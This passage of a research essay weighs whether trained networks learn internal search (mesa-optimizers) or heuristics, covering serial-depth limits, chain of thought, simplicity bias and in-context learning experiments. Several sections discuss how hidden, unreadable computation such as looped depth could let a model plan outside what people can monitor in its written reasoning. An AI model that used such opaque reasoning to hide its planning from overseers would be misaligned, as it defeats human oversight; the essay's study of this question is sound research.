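A search can also save the answers to subproblems that keep coming up. Someone who has worked out the way to the airport doesn't need to work it out again for every trip. Wentworth says this speeds up search, but he doesn't count it as a heuristic because it mostly doesn't change where the search looks. A network that saved enough answers would start to resemble a collection of rules, though it could still use search when no saved answer applied.

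The last part of the reply is recursion, which splits a problem into smaller ones, as in finding a route to Seattle by way of Sacramento. Suppose the planner in the ten-step example knows a halfway point that the plan must pass through. Each half then has 3⁵, or 243, sequences, so the planner checks 486 instead of 59,049. Even if it has to try ten possible halfway points, it checks only 4,860. Vendrov's budget would allow about a million multiply-adds for each sequence. This gain is why Wentworth expects the search to be retargetable.

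### What Vendrov accepted

Vendrov called the existence of general-purpose heuristic generators "a strong argument" for expecting training to select something like A\*. Vendrov also agreed that recursion creates an even stronger bias toward such a search, but only in recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their internal state back through the same parameters.

An ordinary transformer can't do this within a forward pass, because each layer has its own parameters. If layers 10 to 20 contain a search, the network can't send a subproblem back to layer 10, so it needs another copy of the search in later layers. Three levels of recursion would take three copies, or 150,000 bits in the break-even example, and the search would become shorter than separate rules at 834 kinds of question instead of 278. Recursion would then make the search faster but reduce the compactness that was supposed to favour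 it.

Vendrov moved "substantially" towards expecting A\*-like algorithms inside trained networks, and added Wentworth's arguments to the caveats in the original post. Vendrov now took search seriously mainly because it could be efficient. Vendrov still thought the 2019 compression argument, that training would select search for being short, was wrong for current training methods, because gradient descent favours small parameter values instead of short programs.

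### How much fits in one pass

Vendrov's figure of 50 serial steps was a rough guess. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the limit more carefully. They count the basic operations in the longest chain where each operation depends on the result of the one before. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculate upper limits of 4,490 operations for the smallest model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high.

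A chain of thousands of operations contains fewer search steps than operations, because much of the chain consists of sums, and adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result in complexity theory showing that, if widely believed conjectures hold, circuits this shallow can't solve some planning problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

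A formula from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows why larger models gain so little. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer and S is the length of the text (they round each logarithm up). With 50 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 50 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,100. Doubling the width raises it only to 4,300, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 8,200. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth had grown slowly in open models over recent years, and that none of those that reason in writing exceeded 17,000.

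The maze example runs into this limit. Checking whether a maze has a way through means checking whether two points in a network of corridors are connected. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence, based on standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this directly for networks of every size. Making the transformer wider isn't a practical fix, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a transformer can follow many routes in parallel. A given model may therefore solve quite large mazes in one pass. But the compression argument was strongest for very long mazes, and for those the short program eventually needs more layers than the model has.

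### What written reasoning changes

When a model writes out its reasoning, its number of layers no longer limits the whole computation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to require many steps in order, such as squaring a number repeatedly or tracking a series of rearrangements. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed altogether.

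How much a transformer can compute depends on how much it writes before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the model gains very little if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If it grows with the square of the length, the model can run a standard algorithm for checking whether one point in a network can be reached from another. Ignoring constant factors, that is about a million tokens for a 1,000-token question. With no limit on the writing, a transformer can imitate any computer program, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting.

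The most important change for Wentworth's side is that the model can now reuse its parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the written tokens as "a kind of recurrent state". With a single stored copy of its search, a model can write down a subproblem, solve it and return to the main problem. In the break-even example, the crossing falls from 834 back to 278. Reusing parameters in this way nearly satisfies Vendrov's condition about recurrent networks, although the model is still a transformer. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues predicted that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimizers, because it gives a network more time to finish its computation.

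Vendrov's objection still applies to brute force. At ten tokens per candidate, writing out all 59,049 sequences would take about 590,000 tokens, so a model that searches in writing has to eliminate most options early, as Wentworth's shopper does. Developers can also penalise long reasoning during training, which would bring back the time penalty that Hubinger and colleagues expected to discourage search.

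The extra computation also doesn't have to go into search. Gauss-Jordan elimination, for example, takes many sequential steps that a model can write out. This makes it hard to tell whether gains from written reasoning come from search. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three open models the same questions with and without room to write out their reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics questions. It added between 0 and 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual and science questions, although the models may have seen some of those questions in training. Accuracy without written reasoning also fell as questions needed more steps, while accuracy with it stayed roughly level.

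These results are good evidence that the limit on serial steps affects ordinary questions, but weak evidence for search. One of the mathematics sets consists of word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, which a model can work through in order without considering alternatives.

Written reasoning may reduce the pressure for search inside a single pass, since each pass only has to produce the next piece of text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that models' internal states during written reasoning mostly support the next local step and contain little of a long-range plan. A model could therefore search well over a page of text while each pass relied largely on heuristics. People could monitor that search more easily than one hidden in the layers, provided the text reflected what the model was doing.

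Some newer designs add serial steps without adding readable text. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, so it can reuse a search within one pass. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out the deterministic computations of written reasoning in the same number of iterations. Google's DiffusionGemma also adds serial steps, by revising a whole block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper limit on the model's hidden serial depth at 608,016 if people can't interpret the intermediate rounds and 23,571 if they can. The limit for a comparable ordinary model is 21,235.

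In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra, a leading commercial model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth would let a search that advances one step at a time look at most about twice as far ahead. With three choices per step, going from ten steps to twenty raises the number of sequences from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion, so the extra depth would mainly help a search that could already rule out nearly all of them.

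## Whether gradient descent favours short programs

The basic loss doesn't measure program length, so if training prefers compact networks, the preference has to come from somewhere else. Wentworth's explanation is that if a method needs exact values for only a few parameters, the others can vary without changing the answers. Many settings of the network then compute the same thing, so training is more likely to arrive at one of them.

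Suppose a network has ten parameters, each with 256 possible values. A method that needs exact values for four of them leaves six free, so 256⁶ (2⁴⁸) settings implement it. A method that needs eight exact values leaves two free, so only 65,536 settings implement it, and the first method is about 4.3 billion times as common. In general, each extra bit that a method fixes halves its share of the settings.

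In the break-even example, the search program was 1.75 million bits shorter than separate rules for 10,000 kinds of question. If each bit of program fixed one bit of parameters, the search would be 2^1,750,000 times as common as the rules. The premise would then be close to certain, so the argument depends heavily on whether shorter programs fix fewer parameters.

### The simplicity-bias bound

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, give the idea a mathematical form. They treat a network as a map from parameter settings to functions, where a function is the full list of which output goes with which input. If someone draws the parameters at random, the probability P(f) of getting function f has a ceiling:

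P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

- K̃(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No procedure can calculate the true value in general, so experimenters often use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how far a compressor can shorten the list of outputs by finding repeated patterns.
- a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f.

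With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound, so twenty extra bits lower it about a millionfold. Functions drawn at random usually lie close to the bound. The theorem behind it shows what form a bias would take, but doesn't prove that a network has one. It requires that many parameter settings produce the same function.

That last condition answers an objection from Vendrov. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vladimir Nesov defended the volume argument, and Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single N × N table of numbers. In general, the shortest description of what this model does is the table itself. Some tables have shorter descriptions, but a random table is almost never one of them, so the pressure towards short descriptions is "infinitesimal". This is correct for the table, where different settings compute different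 functions, but a network with several layers has far more redundancy.

### Experiments on small networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

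Some functions appeared again and again, whereas without a bias almost certainly none would have appeared even twice. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Extending the fitted curve gives an estimate that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

This experiment involved no training. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume, to apply it to trained networks, that gradient descent is about equally likely to reach any of the parameter settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the connection by changing the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with tanh activation functions, in which a wider spread of starting parameters weakens this bias. They varied the spread from 1 to 8, trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations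 and tested them on the other 64.

About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 training answers, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias towards simple functions did well, while those with a weak bias did significantly worse and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reached particular functions about as often as randomly sampling networks that fit the training data would.

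The weak bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, a function's probability falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, so every level of complexity gets a similar total probability.

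A rough calculation shows how the training data then affects which function is learned. A 30-bit target starts with a probability of about 2⁻³⁰. A typical complex function matches 64 yes-or-no answers by luck with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, so the target is more likely by a factor of about 17 billion. A 100-bit target would be less likely than the lucky match. By the same reasoning, training could pick out a 50,000-bit search only if the training answers carried more than about 50,000 bits of information, which a language model's training data easily does.

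This is good evidence that small networks favour simple functions. But the strength of the preference depends on design choices, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) singles out the activation function.

### What is simple for a transformer

Researchers have found a simplicity bias in transformers too, but it favours programs that suit a transformer. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data. RASP is a language whose commands match the operations of a transformer's layers, so a program that is short in an ordinary programming language can be long in RASP.

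A function can have a short program and still be highly sensitive to changes in its input. One example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A line or two of code can compute it by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it at every 1. But changing any digit changes the answer, so parity is as sensitive as a function can be. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers are biased towards low-sensitivity functions, more so than an older recurrent design, and that they have difficulty learning parity although they can represent it.

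*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a version of this for randomly initialised transformers. On long enough inputs, functions for which every input has at least one digit that would change the answer if flipped occupy a set of parameters with zero volume. The theory predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn one such function, FIRST, even though it is a very short program that only reports the first digit.

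In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) showed that a short solution can exist without training finding it. They built a transformer by hand to compute parity, with a description length of about 870 bits under their coding scheme. It answered every question correctly, including strings longer than those in training. They then trained the same kind of network from random parameters with a loss that directly penalised description length. The trained network took about 2.8 million bits to describe. It got every training question right but only 60.4 per cent of the longer strings, compared with 56.4 per cent when trained with an ordinary loss.

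The penalty favoured the short solution, but gradient descent still didn't reach it. This was one small task, and the optimizer may have had a weakness that a better one would avoid. Still, the result is direct evidence against the idea that training finds the shortest program that fits the data.

Search may have the same problem as parity. A\* is short to write because it repeats a few instructions, but a forward pass needs a separate copy of them for each round. The Boolean results would support search inside a forward pass only if search were also short when written as a transformer.

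Lucius Bushnaq's essay *From SLT to AIT* (2025) examines how closely a random choice of parameters resembles a random choice of program. A random choice of program favours short programs because they can be padded. If a 100-bit program performs a task, so does a 120-bit program made of the same instructions plus 20 bits of junk, and there are about a million ways to fill those 20 bits. Bushnaq expects some network architectures to have no equivalent of padding. Transformers that write out their reasoning are better candidates because they can imitate a general-purpose computer, but when Bushnaq tried to prove the result for them, it was harder than expected.

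### Small parameters and short descriptions

Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours small parameters over short programs, which also offers a rival explanation for why trained networks generalise. Developers often use weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters during training and so favours a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). Vendrov thinks this is what keeps networks from merely memorising.

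Vendrov also had an empirical argument against parameter volume. If most parameters were free to vary, developers should be able to distil GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by training a model 10 to 100 times smaller to imitate it. In 2022, Vendrov estimated that distilling could shrink the model by only about a factor of two before performance dropped sharply, and concluded that most of the parameters were essential.

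Bushnaq saw no reason to expect a factor of ten. Half the directions in parameter space being free is enough to make the volume enormous. For GPT-3, half is 87.5 billion directions, and one free bit in each would multiply the number of settings by 2^87,500,000,000. A free direction may also involve many parameters changing together, in which case nobody can simply delete the free parameters. Bushnaq's reply seems right, and distillation also measures everything a model has stored, including facts, so it shows little about whether the model's method of answering is compact.

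On the main disagreement, Bushnaq had some mathematics hinting that low norm and short description were "equivalent-ish". Vendrov said that this would be a crux if the two gave roughly the same selection pressure. Bushnaq's sketch had two steps:

1. The width of a low point in the loss depends on how many independent features the network computes and how large they are. Fewer and smaller features make the low point wider, so width behaves like a measure of simplicity.
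2. Penalising large parameters discourages layers from passing on much information, which should leave fewer independent features.

Bushnaq hadn't formalised the second step and wasn't sure that the first gave Kolmogorov complexity, as opposed to something related.

Later work supports the first step better than the second. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Specifying a setting to that tolerance takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. If a model has two parameters and both affect the loss, λ is 1, so a tolerance of 1/256 takes 8 bits. If one of them has no effect, λ is ½ and the same tolerance takes 4 bits.

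Urdshals and colleagues then rounded the parameters of Pythia language models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98). This links volume to compressibility in real transformers, although the estimates of λ are sensitive to how researchers set them up. But the code in this theory gives short names to solutions that take up a lot of volume in that architecture, which need not be short programs in any other sense.

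Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) give evidence against the second step in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They point out that a small number can hold a lot of information. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10. They took small recurrent networks that solved language tasks perfectly and used an evolutionary search to modify them under different penalties.

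| Task | Perfect network at the start (bits) | After a description-length penalty (bits) | After an L2 penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 139 | 139 | 600 |
| Matching brackets, one type | 113 | 113 | 1,140 |
| Matching brackets, two types | 579 | 327 | 2,248 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,200 |

The L2 penalty let the networks grow to fit chance patterns in the training sample, which made their predictions on the test data worse. Gradient descent with an L2 penalty also moved perfect networks away from their solutions on the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could try it. In these networks, at least, preferring a low norm leads to different solutions from preferring a short description.

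Simplicity does not always depend on weight decay either. Vendrov illustrates the effect of the norm with a small network that first memorised its training questions and later switched to a general method, which is known as grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which networks grokked without weight decay, and one in which a network grokked while its norm was rising.

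Limited capacity is another possible source of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues imitated limited capacity by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. This greatly helped the learner with no bias toward simple functions, which made the fewest errors when the limit matched the target function's complexity. It made little difference to the strongly biased network, as long as the limit didn't exclude the target.

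Using the same parameters in every layer could help more. Shaw and colleagues show that the description length of such a transformer need not grow with the number of steps it runs. Ordinary transformers get a similar benefit only when they write out their steps.

### A simple function can have a complicated mechanism

The Boolean experiments measure the complexity of a network's list of outputs, not how the network produces them. If a search and a bag of heuristics give the same answer to every possible question, they compute the same function. P(f) includes both, so a bias towards that function can't favour one over the other.

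Wentworth's volume argument applies to mechanisms, because it counts the parameters that each method needs. In principle, a researcher could take all the networks that compute one function and see how many of them use search. Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues didn't sort their networks this way.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is also a poor guide to whether a search could have produced the answers. A short program can calculate the digits of pi, but a compressor that looks for repetition can barely shorten them. The same could be true of the shortest routes through a thousand mazes, which a short search program can find even though the list of turns looks irregular. A bias towards outputs with visible patterns wouldn't necessarily favour a function that solves mazes.

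Two networks may also agree on the training questions but differ on others. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in essentially different ways and so generalise differently. In that case the bias can favour one network over the other, but it favours the simpler function, which needn't be the one that a search computes.

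Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared mechanisms directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so researchers can also draw every internal neuron's response as a picture. Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that draws a skull and used gradient descent to train another to draw the same skull.

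The two networks' outputs matched, but their internal structures were very different. The evolved network built the skull from a few regular parts. The trained one had split single concepts into disconnected pieces that did the same job in different places. Kumar and colleagues compare this to code full of copied and pasted logic. They suggest that a large model might likewise have separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and arithmetic in physics.

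That would be a failure of unification as well as of compression. But the evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, and the evolved networks had the advantage of growing from smaller ones under human selection. The idea that language models are built this way is a conjecture.

Sheppard and colleagues found that changing the loss can make a network's mechanism tidier. They trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. In a network that draws a butterfly, this made the internal patterns more regular while the picture stayed nearly the same.

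They also tried rewarding compressibility in a transformer learning division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97, like hours on a clock). With weight decay alone, a typical run fitted the training questions in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to answer new ones reliably. Adding the reward cut the time to answer new questions reliably by a factor of about 12. So ordinary training reached a regular mechanism, but only long after it had found an irregular one that fitted the training data equally well.

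### When the simplest function is a shortcut

Even a strong bias towards simplicity can work against search, because a shortcut is often simpler than the method the developers wanted. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training questions for reasons that don't hold on other questions.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two labels needed. One feature needed only one piece, while the complex features needed four because their labels alternated across five bands.

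To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one group of features among the test examples so that it no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks did learn the complex features when the simple one was missing.

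The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when the vehicle was the only clue. An L2 penalty and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) didn't remove the bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such studies use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition, so the effect may be less extreme on natural data.

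In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95 per cent accurate and left the complex features fully accurate. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. They scored 98 to nearly 100 per cent on the training data but about 95 per cent on new data, which suggests they had memorised most of the exceptions. A crude rule with a list of exceptions is much closer to a bag of heuristics than to a compact general method.

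An ideal compressor would switch to a complex feature once it had enough data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95 per cent of the time, while a search takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.286 bits per question, so the search has the shorter total once there are about 3,143 questions or more.

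Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. More data can therefore cause a network to switch away from a shortcut, although the networks of Shah and colleagues didn't. But this happens only if the shortcut gets some training questions wrong. If it answers them all correctly, the search remains 900 bits longer than the shortcut, however many more questions of the same kind the developers add.

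## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

The coverage argument is about adding new kinds of questions, not more questions of the same kind, which may leave a shortcut in place. Several research groups have tested the argument by training small transformers on a chosen number of tasks, D, and then giving them unseen tasks. D corresponds to N in the 2019 toy model, except that the experimenters know the value of D.

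In the basic experiment, each question consists of input-output pairs from one task, followed by a new input whose output the network has to predict. The network has to work out the task from these pairs alone, and it has to do so within the forward pass because its parameters stay fixed while it answers. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The network can store all D tasks, identify which one produced the pairs and apply it. Alternatively, it can estimate the task from the pairs alone, using a general method that also works on tasks outside the training set. Researchers usually call the first method "memorizing". Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, consider that label misleading because a network that has stored the tasks still answers new questions about them.

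### Regression with D known weight vectors

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known version of this experiment. A task is a list of eight weights, and an input is a list of eight random numbers. The output is the sum of each number times its weight, plus noise. With two weights, 3 and −1, the input (2, 5) would give 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1 before noise. Raventós and colleagues drew D lists of weights before training and trained the networks only on those, with new inputs and noise every time. Their main network trained on 128 million sequences of up to 16 input-output pairs.

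This set-up is useful because statisticians know the best possible method in each case. If the task is always one of D stored vectors w₁ to w_D, the best estimate is a weighted average:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_D w_D

Each share pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that wᵢ makes on the pairs shown and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored vector that fits the pairs badly gets almost no share. If the task can instead be any vector from the same bell-curve distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

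ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is one of the inputs shown, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large weights, and it doesn't use the stored vectors.

To see the difference, suppose each task has a single weight, and the stored tasks have weights 1 and 2.5. Every input shown is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, though both methods assume a noise variance of 0.25.

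| True weight | Method | Estimate after 1 pair | After 4 pairs | After 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (stored) | Memorizing | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2.5 (stored) | Ridge | 2.00 | 2.35 | 2.46 |
| 2 (new) | Memorizing | 2.23 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 (new) | Ridge | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.97 |

Memorizing gives an almost exact answer on the stored task after one pair. On the new task, further pairs move its estimate towards the nearest stored weight, which is wrong, while ridge regression approaches the correct weight, 2.

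With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing method, doing about as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks rose further, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

To find out whether there was a real threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept D fixed and trained on more sequences. Up to about 16,384 tasks, extra training brought the network closer to the memorizing method. From 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing method has the lowest possible training loss at every D. For a network with half the layers and half the width, the change came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

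Raventós and colleagues built an estimator that blurred the stored vectors by replacing each one with a cloud of nearby vectors, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this estimator at moderate values of D, so it wasn't just blurring its stored vectors.

They also made the questions harder by raising the number of weights from 8 to 16 and then 32, doubling the number of pairs each time. The threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. So difficulty alone didn't push the network towards the general method here, and harder questions required a greater variety of tasks before it learned that method. Still, the threshold only doubled each time, while the space of possible weight vectors grows exponentially with the number of weights.

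### Model size and memory

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made tasks from pictures of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a different random transformation and shuffled which label went with which digit. The network was given labelled pictures from one task and had to label another picture from the same task.

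Three kinds of behaviour appeared as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, the network memorized them so thoroughly that the labelled pictures made no difference. With more, the pictures helped it identify the task, but only if the task came from training. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, the pictures also helped on new tasks.

The general method also worked on a different set of pictures. After 99 labelled examples, a network trained only on digits could classify pictures of clothing with 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 per cent. A classifier updated by ordinary gradient descent after each of 99 examples reached 51 per cent.

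Kirsch and colleagues compared the transformer with a simpler network that saw one picture at a time and so couldn't learn from examples. The number of tasks the simpler network could fit rose in proportion to its size. The transformer followed the same pattern up to a certain size, above which it could handle seemingly any number of tasks. Across several architectures, success depended less on the number of parameters than on how much information the network could carry forward from the examples.

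By contrast, Raventós and colleagues found that making their small network deeper or wider raised the threshold number of tasks at which it stopped memorizing. The two results are compatible if a network needs a certain size to run the general method, and any size beyond that gives it more room to store tasks. The compression premise would predict the higher threshold, since a larger network can hold more rules before it runs out of space.

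### Why longer training can bring memorizing back

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a balance between low loss and low complexity. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on guessing which coloured ball would come out of an urn next. In each case the network's predictions soon resembled a mixture of the memorizing method, M, and the general method, G. In their account, the share of M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

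η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL(D) is the average loss of G minus the average loss of M on the training tasks.
- ΔK(D)^β is the complexity penalty on M. It stands for log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K is the length in bits of each method's code and stored data after compression.
- α, β and γ are constants that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the network's predictions.

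K_M grows with the number of tasks because M has to store them, but K_G does not grow. This is similar to the earlier break-even calculation for rules and search, except that it also includes the amount of training.

N appears only in the loss term. Early in training that term is small, so the penalty keeps η negative and the network uses the general method. But M is slightly better on the training tasks, so the loss term grows in M's favor with each step while the penalty stays the same. Eventually the loss term outweighs the penalty and the network goes back to memorizing, which improves its answers on the training tasks but worsens them on new tasks.

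Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and the penalty is 20. After 10,000 steps, η is 100 × 0.1 − 20 = −10, so the general method supplies over 99.99 per cent of the prediction. After 40,000 steps, η is 0 and the shares are equal. By 90,000 steps, η is 10 and memorizing has taken over almost completely. In general, the crossover comes at

N* = (ΔK(D)^β / γΔL(D))^(1/(1−α))

If doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty to 40 and lowers ΔL to 0.08, the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 250,000. In the urn experiments, the time before the return to memorizing also grew faster than the number of tasks. If there are so many tasks that the two methods give almost the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the model may never return to memorizing in practice.

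With three constants for each set of 11 training runs, the formula accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. Its weak point is K, which measures the length of an ordinary program rather than one suited to a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code length of the general method by five to get a good fit.

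They also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, extra training only makes the network more general. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network kept getting closer to both the general method and the memorizing one, but it approached the memorizing one faster. They expect that it would eventually return to memorizing, though their runs ended at 100,000 steps, before it did. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small network above the threshold for two million steps without seeing a return. Neither result shows what would happen with unlimited training, but developers have little reason to worry about a return that takes longer than any training run.

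### Speed or capacity

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found a case where a network generalized even though it still had room to memorize. They gave a small transformer 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The network could find the matching item and copy its label, or ignore the examples and recall the label from training. It learned to copy when the training set contained more than about 10,000 items.

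Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this with a simplified network in which separate parts do the copying and the recalling, and the final answer is the sum of their outputs. The parts are largely independent, but they train on the same loss. Once one part gets the answers right, little error remains to train the other, so the outcome depends on which part learns faster.

The time to memorize grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7. The time to learn copying didn't depend on the number of items, but grew in proportion to the number of examples shown. Doubling the examples should therefore multiply the threshold number of items by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. In the original transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41, close to the predicted 1.43. Given enough time, the recalling part could memorize every training set tested, up to 50,000 items, so capacity wasn't the limit.

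Chance also affected whether a network learned to copy. With 9,666 items, close to the threshold, some networks did so fairly early and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no term for starting parameters, so it can't account for this difference.

Nguyen and Reddy also give a different reason for the return to memorizing. After copying takes over, the recalling part keeps learning very slowly. In their simplified network, copying then fades only if training applies weight decay to the copying part.

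The two papers, both co-authored by Gautam Reddy, conflict less than they appear to. Wurgaft and colleagues predict a network's behaviour without looking inside it, while Nguyen and Reddy describe how its parts compete. Nguyen and Reddy also accept that capacity may matter in other settings.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both effects in one network. Their tasks were random rules for producing sequences of ten symbols, where the chance of each symbol depends only on the one before. With fewer than about 94 rules, the network memorized them before it could learn the general method. Slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorization, by telling the network which rule was in use, raised the threshold tenfold. Neither change reduced the network's capacity, so this threshold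 depends on how quickly the network memorizes relative to how quickly it learns the general method.

Above the first threshold, the network learned the general method but later went back to memorizing. The time before it went back grew so steeply with the number of rules that Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold, near 7,000 rules, beyond which it would never go back. They attribute this second threshold to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve rules. Their estimate is an extrapolation, because a finite training run can't show that the network would never go back.

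### Two models with exact mathematics

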